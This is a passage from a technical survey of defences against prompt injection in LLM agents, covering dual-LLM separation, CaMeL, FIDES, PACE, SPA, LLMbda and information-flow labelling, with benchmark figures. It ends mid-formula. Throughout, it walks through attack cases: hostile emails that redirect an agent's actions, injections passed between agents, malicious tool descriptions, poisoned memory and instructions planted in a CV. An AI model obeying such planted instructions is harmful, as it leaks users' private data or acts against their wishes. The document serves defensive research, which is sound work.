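Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to test a simple version in which the planning model never saw untrusted data returned by a tool. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. Both counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The protected agent completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary one.

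Willison allows one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model only has to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them and pass it on.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planning model removes the protection. The user still reads the quarantined model's output, so a hostile summary could persuade them to paste private data into a website. The controller has to block unapproved links and images, which can leak data.

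### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, including Willison's. Each gives up some flexibility in return for a restriction that code can enforce.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker can write in the user's prompt |
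| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it sees any results | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a checked value, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never sees untrusted text | Control the quarantined model's output |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any data arrives | Control data that the program handles |
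| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

In one example of map-reduce, a user wants this month's invoices emailed to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and the agent sends the files that pass. An attacker can still get a hostile file sent to accounting, but could have done the same with a fake invoice. RobustRAG's vote is similar in that each passage can affect only the answer generated from it.

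Context minimisation is the one pattern aimed mainly at a hostile user. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the program then removes the request from the context, so the instruction is no longer there when the model writes the offer.

### A plan written as a program

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on the code-then-execute pattern and adds a check on data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model writes a program in a restricted form of Python from the user's request and trusted tool descriptions. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like any other function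 and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.

For the Project X request, the program could be as short as this:

```
emails  = search_mailbox("Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the progress", emails)
manager = look_up_my_manager()
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

The planning model writes all four lines before the search runs. Assume that the third line consults a company directory that outsiders can't edit. The outsider's email then has the following influence:

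| Part of the plan | Can the outsider's email change it? |
|---|---|
| The search term | No |
| Which emails the search finds | Yes, by mentioning Project X |
| The request to the quarantined model | No, but the model may disobey it |
| The text of the summary | Yes, completely |
| The recipient | No |
| The number of emails sent | No |

The outsider wanted the top email in the mailbox. Even if the quarantined model follows the outsider's instruction, it can only produce text. The program sends that text to the manager, so the outsider receives nothing.

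The manager may still receive a false progress report or a link to a fraudulent website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the message could even carry a new injection. If the manager's own assistant reads it, the attack may start again.

CaMeL provides a property that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if its tool calls always follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The program may contain branches. Suppose the user also asks the agent to alert the whole team if any email reports a delay. An outsider can then set off the alert by sending an email that reports a false delay. The paper calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a violation, because the program already contained both branches.

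Developers can also inspect a complete plan before the agent acts. CaMeLoT adds this step to CaMeL. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, which searches all paths through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. For instance, a security team might require approval before the agent disconnects any computer from the network. If the agent could disconnect a computer without approval on some path, CaMeLoT rejects the plan before any tool runs and sends that path to the planning model so it can repair the plan. CaMeLoT assumes that loops might repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

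### The right action with the wrong contents

The Project X plan is a favourable case because its recipient is fixed and trustworthy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a harder request, in which the user asks for a reply to an email that gives the sender the information they want, based on the user's recent emails. A sensible plan is to read the email, search the mailbox, have the quarantined model draft a reply and send the draft to the sender.

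If the sender is an attacker, that plan can send them the user's private mail. The hostile email can get the quarantined model to include material unrelated to the question in the draft. It could even hide the material in invisible characters, so a user who checks the draft might approve it. The attack uses only actions the user asked for, in the order the planning model chose.

An attacker can also manipulate who receives a message. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address there, and sends a message to it. An attacker who can post in the channel could supply a different address. This would do little harm if the message were "Meeting at 3pm", but a great deal if it were a contract.

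A plan that fixes only the names of the tools is weaker still. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits in advance to one command for finding files and one for moving them. If the model fills in the commands' arguments after reading a hostile file, it could find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, distinguish injected instructions from injected data. If an agent searches for news and emails a summary, an attacker who wrote one of the articles can put a falsehood or a fraudulent link in the email without giving the model any instructions. Hiding the article from the planning model does not prevent this.

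CaMeL therefore records the sources of every value and the people who may read it. The interpreter keeps these records as the program combines values, and before each tool call it runs policies, which are ordinary functions that return "allow" or "deny". A policy can deny any call that would send text derived from private emails to someone who isn't a permitted reader. This would stop the reply to the attacker, which planning alone would allow because the plan included sending that reply.

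### Letting a number through

Strict separation gives the planning model no information about untrusted text, which makes some ordinary jobs impossible. For example, an agent can't sensibly fix a software bug if its planning model can't access what the bug report describes.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send the planning model whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance, but not free text.

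This is safer partly because restricted types carry less information. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a score from 0 to 10 about 3.5, while a page of text can carry thousands. A developer could examine what the planning model does after each of the two possible yes-or-no answers, but not after every possible paragraph.

Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't express a command. That is convincing for a score from 0 to 10, but a long enough number can encode any text, and a capable model might decode it. They limit the length of lists for this reason, and it would make sense to limit the size of numbers too.

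Three agents use this design. In the shopping agent, a quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on two measures, how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planning model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. In the scheduling agent, the quarantined model reads the other person's emails and returns choices from a fixed list of time slots.

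The bug-fixing agent needs a more elaborate design. Its quarantined model reads the report and returns the category of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the numbers of suspicious files and lines. A second model, which never sees the report, uses this to write three repair plans in prose. A third model, which has seen the report, compares the plans but may return only the number of the best one. The model that repairs the code gets the chosen plan and the list of suspicious lines.

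| Agent | Attack success, ordinary design | Attack success, restricted types | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The absence of successful attacks mostly confirms that the software worked as designed, because each agent faced only one fixed attack text. The argument for security depends on the narrow channel. The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often, probably because line numbers leave out details that a written explanation of a bug contains.

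A value can have the right type and still be false. A malicious bug report can send the agent to a file that doesn't contain the bug, and enough fake reviews can shift a median. Jacob and colleagues classify this as misinformation, which their design doesn't prevent. The scheduling agent also has to offer the other person some times, so an attacker could keep declining them to learn when the user is free.

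### Tasks that depend on what the text says

Costa and colleagues give a precise test for whether one fixed sequence of actions is enough. For each possible state d of the user's data, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task. The task is data-independent if some single sequence belongs to every S(d), and data-dependent otherwise.

Sending the latest three emails to a colleague is data-independent. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent, provided the quarantined model writes the summary and the plan refers to that summary by name. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because the correct actions depend on what the emails say.

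They classify 26 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing no model to read untrusted text, 51 as needing only the quarantined model to read it, and 20 as data-dependent. Only 2 of the 40 tasks in the office suite, which covers email, calendars and files, are data-dependent, compared with 7 of the 16 banking tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise expect that an email assistant will rarely need untrusted text to determine its actions. Researchers wrote AgentDojo's tasks as tests, though, and people may ask their assistants for different things.

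Some data-dependent tasks are still possible. A program can contain the instruction "if there is a meeting request, create an event", and the quarantined model can determine whether there is one. The planning model only has to write a program that covers both cases. It can't cover every case in advance when the user asks it to complete whatever is on today's to-do list, because the items could require almost any tool.

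Some requests let the text an agent reads determine its actions. Kim, Choi and Lee imagine a user who asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. The agent finds a fake guide whose commands install malicious software. No defence can carry out this request as worded and also prevent the guide from determining the agent's actions, so the user or a policy must specify which guides to trust.

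Planning early also causes more mundane failures. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because the planning model had fixed the program's steps too soon. If an email search for "Project X" finds nothing because the team uses a nickname, an ordinary agent can notice the empty result and search again, but a CaMeL agent does so only if the planning model included a second search. In other cases, a tool returned data for a nearby date or a different machine, and the program used it as if it were the right data.

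### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one calling others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the group.

One system had a coordinator agent, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both handled the result as untrusted data, so the instruction didn't change their programs. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated all the coordinator's requests as its user's, so its planning model read the hostile instruction and added an email to the attacker.

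The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that it can happen in any system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted text, provided users can ask any agent to run one tool and use the result in a call to another. In such a system, some request will make an agent put the untrusted text into another agent's instructions. The system as a whole therefore lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it.

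Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads the message but not the variables, though the program it writes can use them by name. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. In the example, the message would be an instruction to send the enclosed summary to Julie, and the summary would be a variable.

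The team tested five models on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so this benchmark can't show what the design adds for GPT-5.5. The 0.2% figure probably underestimates the risk, because every successful attack on individually protected agents used the gap between agents, and the attacks weren't tailored to that gap.

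Multi-CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the interpreter correctly identifies which values depend on tool outputs, and the existing interpreter misses some indirect dependencies.

### When the tools themselves are hostile

CaMeL's planning model reads descriptions of the available tools, which are treated as trusted. This is risky if users install tools from strangers. In *ACE*, a paper from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Mallick and colleagues demonstrated the problem on IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each app in isolation. A user wanted to compare fares from two taxi apps, but one app's description contained an instruction to leave out the other, so the user saw only one fare.

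ACE keeps the descriptions away from the planner:

1. Using only the user's request and, if needed, some trusted background, a model makes up the tools it would like to have, such as a document loader and a text summariser. It then writes a program that uses them.
2. Another model decides which installed apps could play each part. It judges each pairing separately, so an app's description can't affect the decision about a rival.
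3. The system checks where the program would send sensitive data, then runs each app in its own container with only the data and permissions it needs.

A hostile app can still get into the plan through an appealing description. It then controls its own output and receives whatever data the program gives it. But its description can't add steps or push out another app.

In 1,054 test cases from one benchmark, ACE never ran the attacker's app. In 2,000 trials from another, it ran the attacker's app three times, each time because the app suited the user's request. One was a market analysis tool, chosen for a question about investing in a new sector. Li and colleagues reasonably don't count these as successful injections, though the distinction might not reassure a user who had installed a malicious analysis tool.

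ACE writes its plans in a restricted form of Python because language models write Python well. Its designers acknowledge that the language's behaviour is too complex for them to guarantee formally that private data stays where it should. They suggest instead a small, purpose-built language with exact rules, for which someone could prove noninterference.

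## How do labels on data stop leaks and unwanted actions?

An agent program can label every piece of data it handles with who may read it and whether an outsider could have written it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy and can refuse the call. The model takes no part in this check, so text in an email can't change the result. The check can also stop leaks that planning in advance doesn't prevent, since a fixed plan can still send private mail to an attacker. This technique, called information-flow control, is decades older than language models. Its main weakness is that labels accumulate as a program combines data, until the policy forbids much of what the user asked for.

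### Two labels and their join

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, either as a level such as "public" or "secret" or as a list of permitted readers. An integrity label records how far to trust the data, either as "trusted" or "untrusted" or as a list of everyone who could have written it. Costa and colleagues give each item both kinds of label.

Labels are ordered by how restrictive they are, and x ⊑ y means that y is at least as restrictive as x. So public ⊑ secret, and trusted ⊑ untrusted. Removing readers from a list makes it more restrictive, so {A, B} ⊑ {B}. Data may pick up a more restrictive label as it moves through the agent, but it can get a less restrictive one only if someone makes a deliberate exception.

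When a program combines two pieces of data, the result needs a label at least as restrictive as both. The least restrictive label that qualifies is their join, written ⊔. Suppose an agent merges a document that A and B may read with one that B and C may read:

{A, B} ⊔ {B, C} = {A, B} ∩ {B, C} = {B}

If A and B may read one document and B and C may read another, only B may read the merged text. The list of possible writers grows when documents are merged. If A and B could have written one document and B and C the other, any of the three could have influenced the result. With simpler labels that only mark data as trusted or untrusted, one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted.

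The join can prevent a leak even when nobody is attacking. Microsoft's post *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also emailed Alex. An agent that has read both emails might include the figures in its reply to Marco. The reply's label is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the program won't send it without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the join would be {Alex, Marco} and the program could send the reply without asking.

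### What an observer can infer

The strongest property that labels might provide is noninterference, which means that changing the secret data can't change anything seen by an observer who isn't allowed to read that data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the user's data that differ only in their secrets, and let O(d) be everything the observer sees when the agent runs on d. Noninterference requires O(d₁) = O(d₂) for every such pair. It also applies to integrity, where changing an outsider's email must not change any action that is supposed to depend only on trusted data.

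Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too strict for an agent, because guaranteeing it would more or less require the program to forbid every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything secret. They aim for explicit secrecy, a weaker property that covers direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a venue if an email says that the event is off:

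```
if event_is_off(emails):
    send_email(to=venue, body="Please cancel our booking")
```

The venue is not allowed to read the emails, and the message copies nothing from them. But the message tells the venue that the event is cancelled, and whether the program sends it depends on the emails, so the program violates noninterference. Explicit secrecy only compares runs that take the same path through the program. On the path that sends this message, the wording is the same whatever the emails contain, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. It would fail if the message quoted an email.

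Such choices can add up to a serious leak. Each choice among 16 calls can reveal up to four bits, so nine choices could convey a ten-digit phone number. A separate rule that untrusted data may not trigger actions reduces this danger, because it stops a hijacked model from making these choices with the tools the rule covers.

### Deliberate exceptions

Labels applied without exceptions would block the Project X request. The task is to tell the manager what the emails contain, but a colleague's email to the user has only the colleague and the user as permitted readers.

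Declassification is a deliberate exception that releases secret data to someone its label excludes. Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity, an exception that accepts untrusted data as trusted for some purpose. If an outsider emails to ask for a meeting and the agent creates a calendar entry in response, the agent has endorsed a small part of that email.

These exceptions would be useless if an attacker could trigger them, so a rule called robust declassification allows a release only when trusted data led to the decision. The user's request can cause the agent to release a summary to the manager, but an instruction in the outsider's email can't cause a release to the outsider.

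### The Project X request with labels

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that applies these ideas. It is easiest to understand by starting from a simpler agent that they also describe, which keeps a single label for its entire context. Each new message joins its label to the context's label. The model's output gets the label of everything the model read, because the program can't tell which parts affected it. Before each tool call, a runtime monitor can apply two basic policies:

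- A consequential action may go ahead only if the choice of tool and its arguments are trusted.
- Data may go out only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

Suppose the search for Project X finds one email from a colleague and one from the outsider, and the program treats the text of every email as untrusted. The labels then change as follows:

| Event | Label of the context | Monitor's decision |
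|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | Trusted, public | None needed |
| The model requests a mailbox search | Trusted, public | Allow |
| Both emails enter the context | Untrusted, only the user may read | None needed |
| The model obeys the outsider and requests an email to the outsider's address | Untrusted, only the user may read | Deny |

The last call breaks both policies. Untrusted text could have prompted it, and the call would send an outsider an email they aren't allowed to read. The system therefore blocks the call, so nothing leaves the mailbox even though the model followed the attacker's instructions.

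Unfortunately, an email to the manager would have the same labels at that point, so the monitor would deny it too. FIDES avoids this by keeping the emails out of the planning model's context, in a refinement of the two-model pattern:

1. The program labels each tool result, field by field where it can.
2. If a field would make the context's label more restrictive, the program stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can read the other fields as usual.
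3. The quarantined model summarises the emails into a new variable, which the planning model names as the body of an email to the manager. The summary takes the join of the context's label and the emails' labels, and the program keeps this label separate from those of the tool and the recipient.
4. The monitor checks the call. The summary is untrusted and only the user may read it, but the planning model chose the action in a trusted context. Under robust declassification, the email goes to the manager.

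The planning model can also inspect a variable's contents. Doing so adds the variable's label to the context's label. If the model then follows the outsider's instructions, the monitor denies the call, as in the table.

For tasks that depend on what an email says, the planning model can read an answer of a fixed type from the quarantined model. FIDES adds the type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, while rejecting untrusted free text. FIDES's AgentDojo tests did not enforce output types because most tasks in that benchmark didn't need them.

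How well labels protect data depends largely on the policy a developer chooses. The tested version of FIDES allows an email call if either all recipients may read the content and the content has no untrusted links, or the planning model chose the call in a trusted context. The second condition ignores the labels of the arguments, so the monitor would allow a requested reply to an outsider even if the hostile email had caused the quarantined model to add private material. A policy that required both conditions would block that reply, but it would also block the summary for the manager. Costa and colleagues applied the stricter policy only to the tool that adds participants to calendar events.

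### What Costa and colleagues prove

Costa and colleagues state that their general agent loop with label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, but they don't present this as a theorem or prove it in the paper. They also give no theorem about FIDES itself, with its variables, quarantined model and typed outputs.

Explicit secrecy has an exact definition. For a run of the agent that starts with data d₁, let g be the function that describes everything the run's tool calls did to the data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any d₂ with the same public data as d₁, g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data. Because g stays fixed, the definition does not account for the possibility that different secrets would have led the agent to make different calls.

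The paper formally proves only one lemma, that applying g to the starting data gives the data the run ended with. The lemma is necessary groundwork, but it involves no labels or policy.

The claim about the loop is plausible. Each result's label is the join of its inputs' labels, so copying can't move a secret into public data if the tools' labels are correct and the policy allows no exceptions. But FIDES's email policy allows exceptions, such as the summary for the manager. The definition also assumes a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input, and it leaves out timing and message sizes. It covers only confidentiality, although the paper's conclusion says that label tracking can enforce integrity too.

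Microsoft goes further in a later post, writing that a policy on where data may go "closes off data exfiltration". In the 2025 paper, an attacker who sees the sequence of tool calls may still infer some secrets from it. Machine-checked proofs of noninterference exist, but for other designs.

### Where the labels come from

Every decision depends on the data being labelled correctly. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, though people may have shared it more widely. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This works in an experiment, but the developer of a real product has no list of the fields attackers will use.

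Correct labels don't guarantee a sensible action. In one test, a user asked the agent to change a password if a bank transaction looked suspicious. The program had hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions from the model but left the trusted amounts and dates visible. The model flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without looking at the descriptions. This broke no policy, because no untrusted data had influenced the decision.

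GitHub's connector for AI agents, which researchers exploited in May 2025, now has an option to label its results. Files and issues from public repositories are labeled public and untrusted, and those from private repositories are labeled private and trusted. An agent that has read both has a private, untrusted context, and a policy can stop it from posting anything in public. Microsoft reports experimental support for such checks in GitHub's command-line coding agent, though users must turn it on and it covers only some tools. The labels are also rough, since a customer's bug report is labeled trusted if an employee pastes it into a private repository.

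Microsoft's example policy for Teams channels allows a message if the context is trusted or if every channel member has permission to read the content. Otherwise, the user sees exactly who would gain access and decides whether to send the message. People may take this decision more seriously than a routine request to approve every message.

### Why labels spread

A context's label can become more restrictive but never less. Suppose a context contains ten emails, each between the user and a different person. Only the user is permitted to read all ten, so the program has to treat even a reply of "Thanks" as text that only the user may read, because any token in the context could have affected it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues call this "taint explosion" in *GIF* (2026).

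Variables postpone the problem and typed outputs reduce it, but neither helps if the planning model needs to read the full text. Costa and colleagues mention another approach, by Siddiqui and colleagues, that looks for a smaller set of messages that produces a similar answer. The program then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer may have a less restrictive label because the model didn't use the other messages to generate it.

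### A separate origin for each argument

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents whose planning model has already read untrusted text. It records where each argument of a tool call came from, instead of giving the call one label for the whole context. It does this by matching each argument against values that the program has already handled. For an email to the manager, it therefore records the origins of the address and the body separately.

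PACE then makes two checks just before the tool runs. The first builds a graph of how data reached the call and looks for paths from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. If it finds any, it proposes a minimum cut to break them, which usually means blocking the call. The second compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises. For example, the Project X request authorises an email to the manager but not one to the outsider.

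Li and colleagues prove that if the path check accepts a proposed cut, the cut separates those sources from the unsafe effect in the recorded graph. Another theorem extends this to real data flows, provided the graph captures every link and the program actually severs the links it cuts. They state that these results do not establish noninterference. Their conditions for capturing a flow exclude text that the model has rewritten without a tracked origin, which can easily happen when it summarizes.

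The proofs apply to a stricter version of PACE than the one in the experiments. If the request authorises a call's effects, the tested version can restore that call after the path check has blocked it. Restoring the call gives up the separation the path check was meant to provide.

On AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents, the path check proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, or about 88%. Restrictions had spread to most calls even though PACE tracked the origin of each argument separately. In a comparison on selected cases, the path check alone reduced the share of completed tasks from 66.7% to zero on AgentDyn and from 76.8% to 13.6% on AgentDojo. The full tested version completed 33.3% of tasks on AgentDyn and 67.2% on AgentDojo. PACE recovered much of the agent's usefulness by letting the user's authorisation override the path check.

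In a small adaptive test on AgentDojo, attackers succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With so few cases, the true rate against PACE could be about 11%. The authorisation check may provide most of this protection, because it stopped every AgentDojo attack when used alone in the comparison.

### Measuring influence instead of assuming it

Štorek and colleagues try to measure how much each passage affects an output. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, calculates how much slight changes to a passage's embedding would shift the model's probabilities for its next token.

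Their main example is an agent that screens job applicants. The employer requires five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. An applicant with two years of JavaScript adds an instruction to the CV telling the agent to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. The method attributes 82 bits of influence to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text. This identifies the passage that influenced the recommendation most, whereas ordinary labels would only have marked the recommendation as untrusted.

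The score for a passage is

½ × Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

Each λᵢ measures how strongly the output responds when the passage's embedding moves in one direction, and τ sets the size of the movement. If the output responds to movement in only one direction and τλ is 3, the score is ½ × log₂ 4, or 1 bit. If it doesn't respond at all, the score is zero.

According to a theorem checked by computer in Lean, the information flowing from these small changes to the next token is at most the score plus an error term that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The theorem assumes that the model responds smoothly to tiny changes around the given prompt.

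This is much weaker than a guarantee against an attacker. An attacker can replace whole sentences, and the theorem doesn't limit the effect of a change that large. A harmless passage might have a low score even though different words in the same place would take over the agent. The working system also estimates the scores instead of calculating them exactly, to save time.

A defense still needs a way to decide how much influence is too much, and whether it is harmful. Štorek and colleagues consider using either a fixed threshold or a second model that reads the most influential passages and answers "allow" or "deny". The second model can take the user's intentions into account, but it also reads the attacker's text, so the final decision again depends on a model that hostile text might fool.

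The scores are still useful for detection. The researchers tested whether hostile or private words ranked higher in runs where the agent had broken a rule. Given one such run and one clean run, the ranking identified the rule-breaking run about 91% of the time on AgentDojo, but only 75% of the time on AgentDAM, a benchmark for privacy leaks. Both figures use the 50 most influential tokens and rely on the benchmarks' own records of which words were hostile or private.

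### Data that outlasts a request

Labels can also follow data from one request to the next. This matters because an attacker's text can stay in an agent's memory until a later task makes it dangerous, as in the CoSnitch attack on Copilot. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. Even if the planning model never reads the invoice, a correct plan could send the money to the attacker.

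SPA stores three things for each result: the value, its label and a short description that the planning model wrote before any tool ran. On Tuesday, the planning model receives the description but not the value. The description is enough to identify the invoice, and the model's plan can retrieve the value by reference, along with its original label. The account number is therefore still labelled untrusted, so the program rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted input.

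The program checks the whole plan before running any of it. It also tracks the choices that explicit secrecy ignores, using a program-counter label. Every action inside an "if" statement or a loop takes on the label of the data that controls it. In the venue example, the cancellation message would become as secret as the emails, even though it copies nothing from them. SPA would reject the plan if its email tool weren't cleared to receive data that secret. The check uses only the labels, not the data, so a rejection can't reveal what the emails contain.

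Girrens and Wang tested SPA on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task into several requests. When a later request needed a result stored by an earlier one, its plan retrieved that result 89.9% of the time, so the descriptions were usually sufficient. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs, compared with 0.3% without label checks and 0.6% when the planning model could also read stored values. These rates are too close to show much about delayed attacks, which the researchers acknowledge their test hardly exercised. The stronger argument for SPA is that a stored value can be retrieved only with its original label.

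The checks also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because users often want an agent to act on information from outside. SPA applies one trust requirement to all of a tool's arguments, so an untrusted note on a payment is as unacceptable as an untrusted account number. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each argument, or marking a value as trusted after it passes a specific check. For example, a payment system could accept the account number from an invoice only if it matched the supplier's number in the company's records.

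## Can the guarantee be proved for the code that runs the agent?

Labels can stop a leak only if the software that tracks them never loses one. British and Swedish researchers found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, then built an interpreter for agent programs and proved by computer that the interpreter's tracking is sound. The proof covers the program that queries the language model, not just a design on paper. It does not cover outside services such as a mail server, and it assumes that developers label data correctly.

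### Leaks in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL's interpreter labels values as it runs a plan. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways a secret can get past the interpreter.

A program can leak a secret through a branch that doesn't run. Suppose a variable starts with the public value "no", and the program changes it to "yes" if an account balance is above some limit. If the balance is above the limit, the interpreter runs that line and labels the variable secret. If the balance is below the limit, the line never runs and the variable stays public, but anyone who reads "no" can tell that the balance is low. An interpreter that labels only what it executes can't detect this leak. Computer scientists have known about the problem since the 1970s.

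The other involves retries. CaMeL may stop a plan because it breaks a policy, then try again. Whether the policy stopped the plan can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most information-flow systems allow a one-bit leak in a single run. But CaMeL's retry loop is ordinary Python code outside the part that tracks labels, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time.

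Garby and colleagues also found that pasting an untrusted value into a longer string made CaMeL treat it as trusted. An email assistant could easily do this by putting a name from a stranger's email into a greeting.

An outsider would struggle to exploit the first two gaps, because CaMeL's planning model writes its program before any untrusted text arrives. However, Nikolaou and colleagues say CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe behaviour even when an attacker has corrupted the plan, and the gaps weaken that protection.

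### A language in which every value has a label

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language that builds programs out of functions. An LLMbda program also has a current conversation with a language model, which it controls with these operations:

- `@p` adds the prompt `p` to the conversation and returns the model's reply;
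- `fork e` runs the program `e` on a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy;
- `clear` empties the conversation.

In LLMbda, a developer can build a quarantined model in a few lines of code. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends the model an email to summarise and keeps only the reply, so the email never enters the main conversation. The separation between the two models is a fixed part of CaMeL's architecture, but a developer using LLMbda can write something different and the proofs still apply.

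In the simplest version, a label marks a value as untrusted, secret, both or neither. The conversation also has a label, and each of the model's replies takes it, as in the single-label agent that Costa and colleagues describe. If a reply is code, LLMbda can run it, but everything the code computes takes the same label. A model that has read an outsider's email can therefore produce only untrusted results, whatever code it writes. The proofs hold for any reply.

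LLMbda handles branches with a program-counter label, as SPA does. The interpreter stops the run if a program would add anything to a public conversation while inside a branch that depends on a secret. An observer may still learn one bit from seeing that the run stopped.

Each tool can check the labels of its arguments. In one demonstration, Alice asks her agent to send Bob a reminder about a meeting, but Bob's last email contains planted text asking for a cancellation instead. An ordinary agent sends the cancellation. An agent that writes its program before reading the email sends the reminder and takes only Bob's address from the email. The email tool requires a trusted subject and body, and the planning model wrote both. The address is untrusted, and the proof gives no assurance about it.

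The Project X summary would fail that check because its text comes from untrusted emails. A program can allow it with `endorse`, which relabels a value as trusted. A reviewer can find every such exception in the code.

An endorsed value can never be more trusted than the code that endorses it, so if a model writes code after reading a hostile email, any endorsements in that code have no effect. But a program might endorse the email before showing it to the model, which would make the model's code trusted too. Garby and colleagues suggest a stricter form of `endorse` that marks each value it relabels and stops the program if it tries to endorse anything derived from a marked value. They have not yet proved exactly what this stricter form guarantees.

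### The theorem

Garby and colleagues call their main result termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It concerns two starting states, written x₀ ∼ x₁, that differ only in data a particular observer isn't allowed to see.

A language model may reply differently each time, so the "probabilistic" result compares probabilities instead of single outputs. Let μ₀(q) be the probability that a run from x₀ finishes and the observer sees the result q, and let μ₁(q) be the same probability for a run from x₁. Strict noninterference would require μ₀(q) = μ₁(q) for every q.

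"Termination-insensitive" means that the hidden data may affect whether a run finishes. A run counts as unfinished if it goes on forever or if the interpreter stops it for breaking a policy. The theorem states that whenever x₀ ∼ x₁, there is some ω such that

μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

In other words, the two sets of probabilities could be made identical just by letting some unfinished runs finish. Suppose the hidden data is either A or B, and the observer can see "yes" or "no":

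| Result | Probability with A | Probability with B | Smallest possible ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "no" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfinished | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |

The last column adds up to 1, so the theorem permits this difference. If B instead gave "yes" with probability 0.3 and "no" with probability 0.6, ω would have to add up to at least 1.1. The theorem guarantees that no LLMbda program without endorsements behaves like that.

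This also limits how much a single run can leak. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. Applying this to every q gives

½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁)/2

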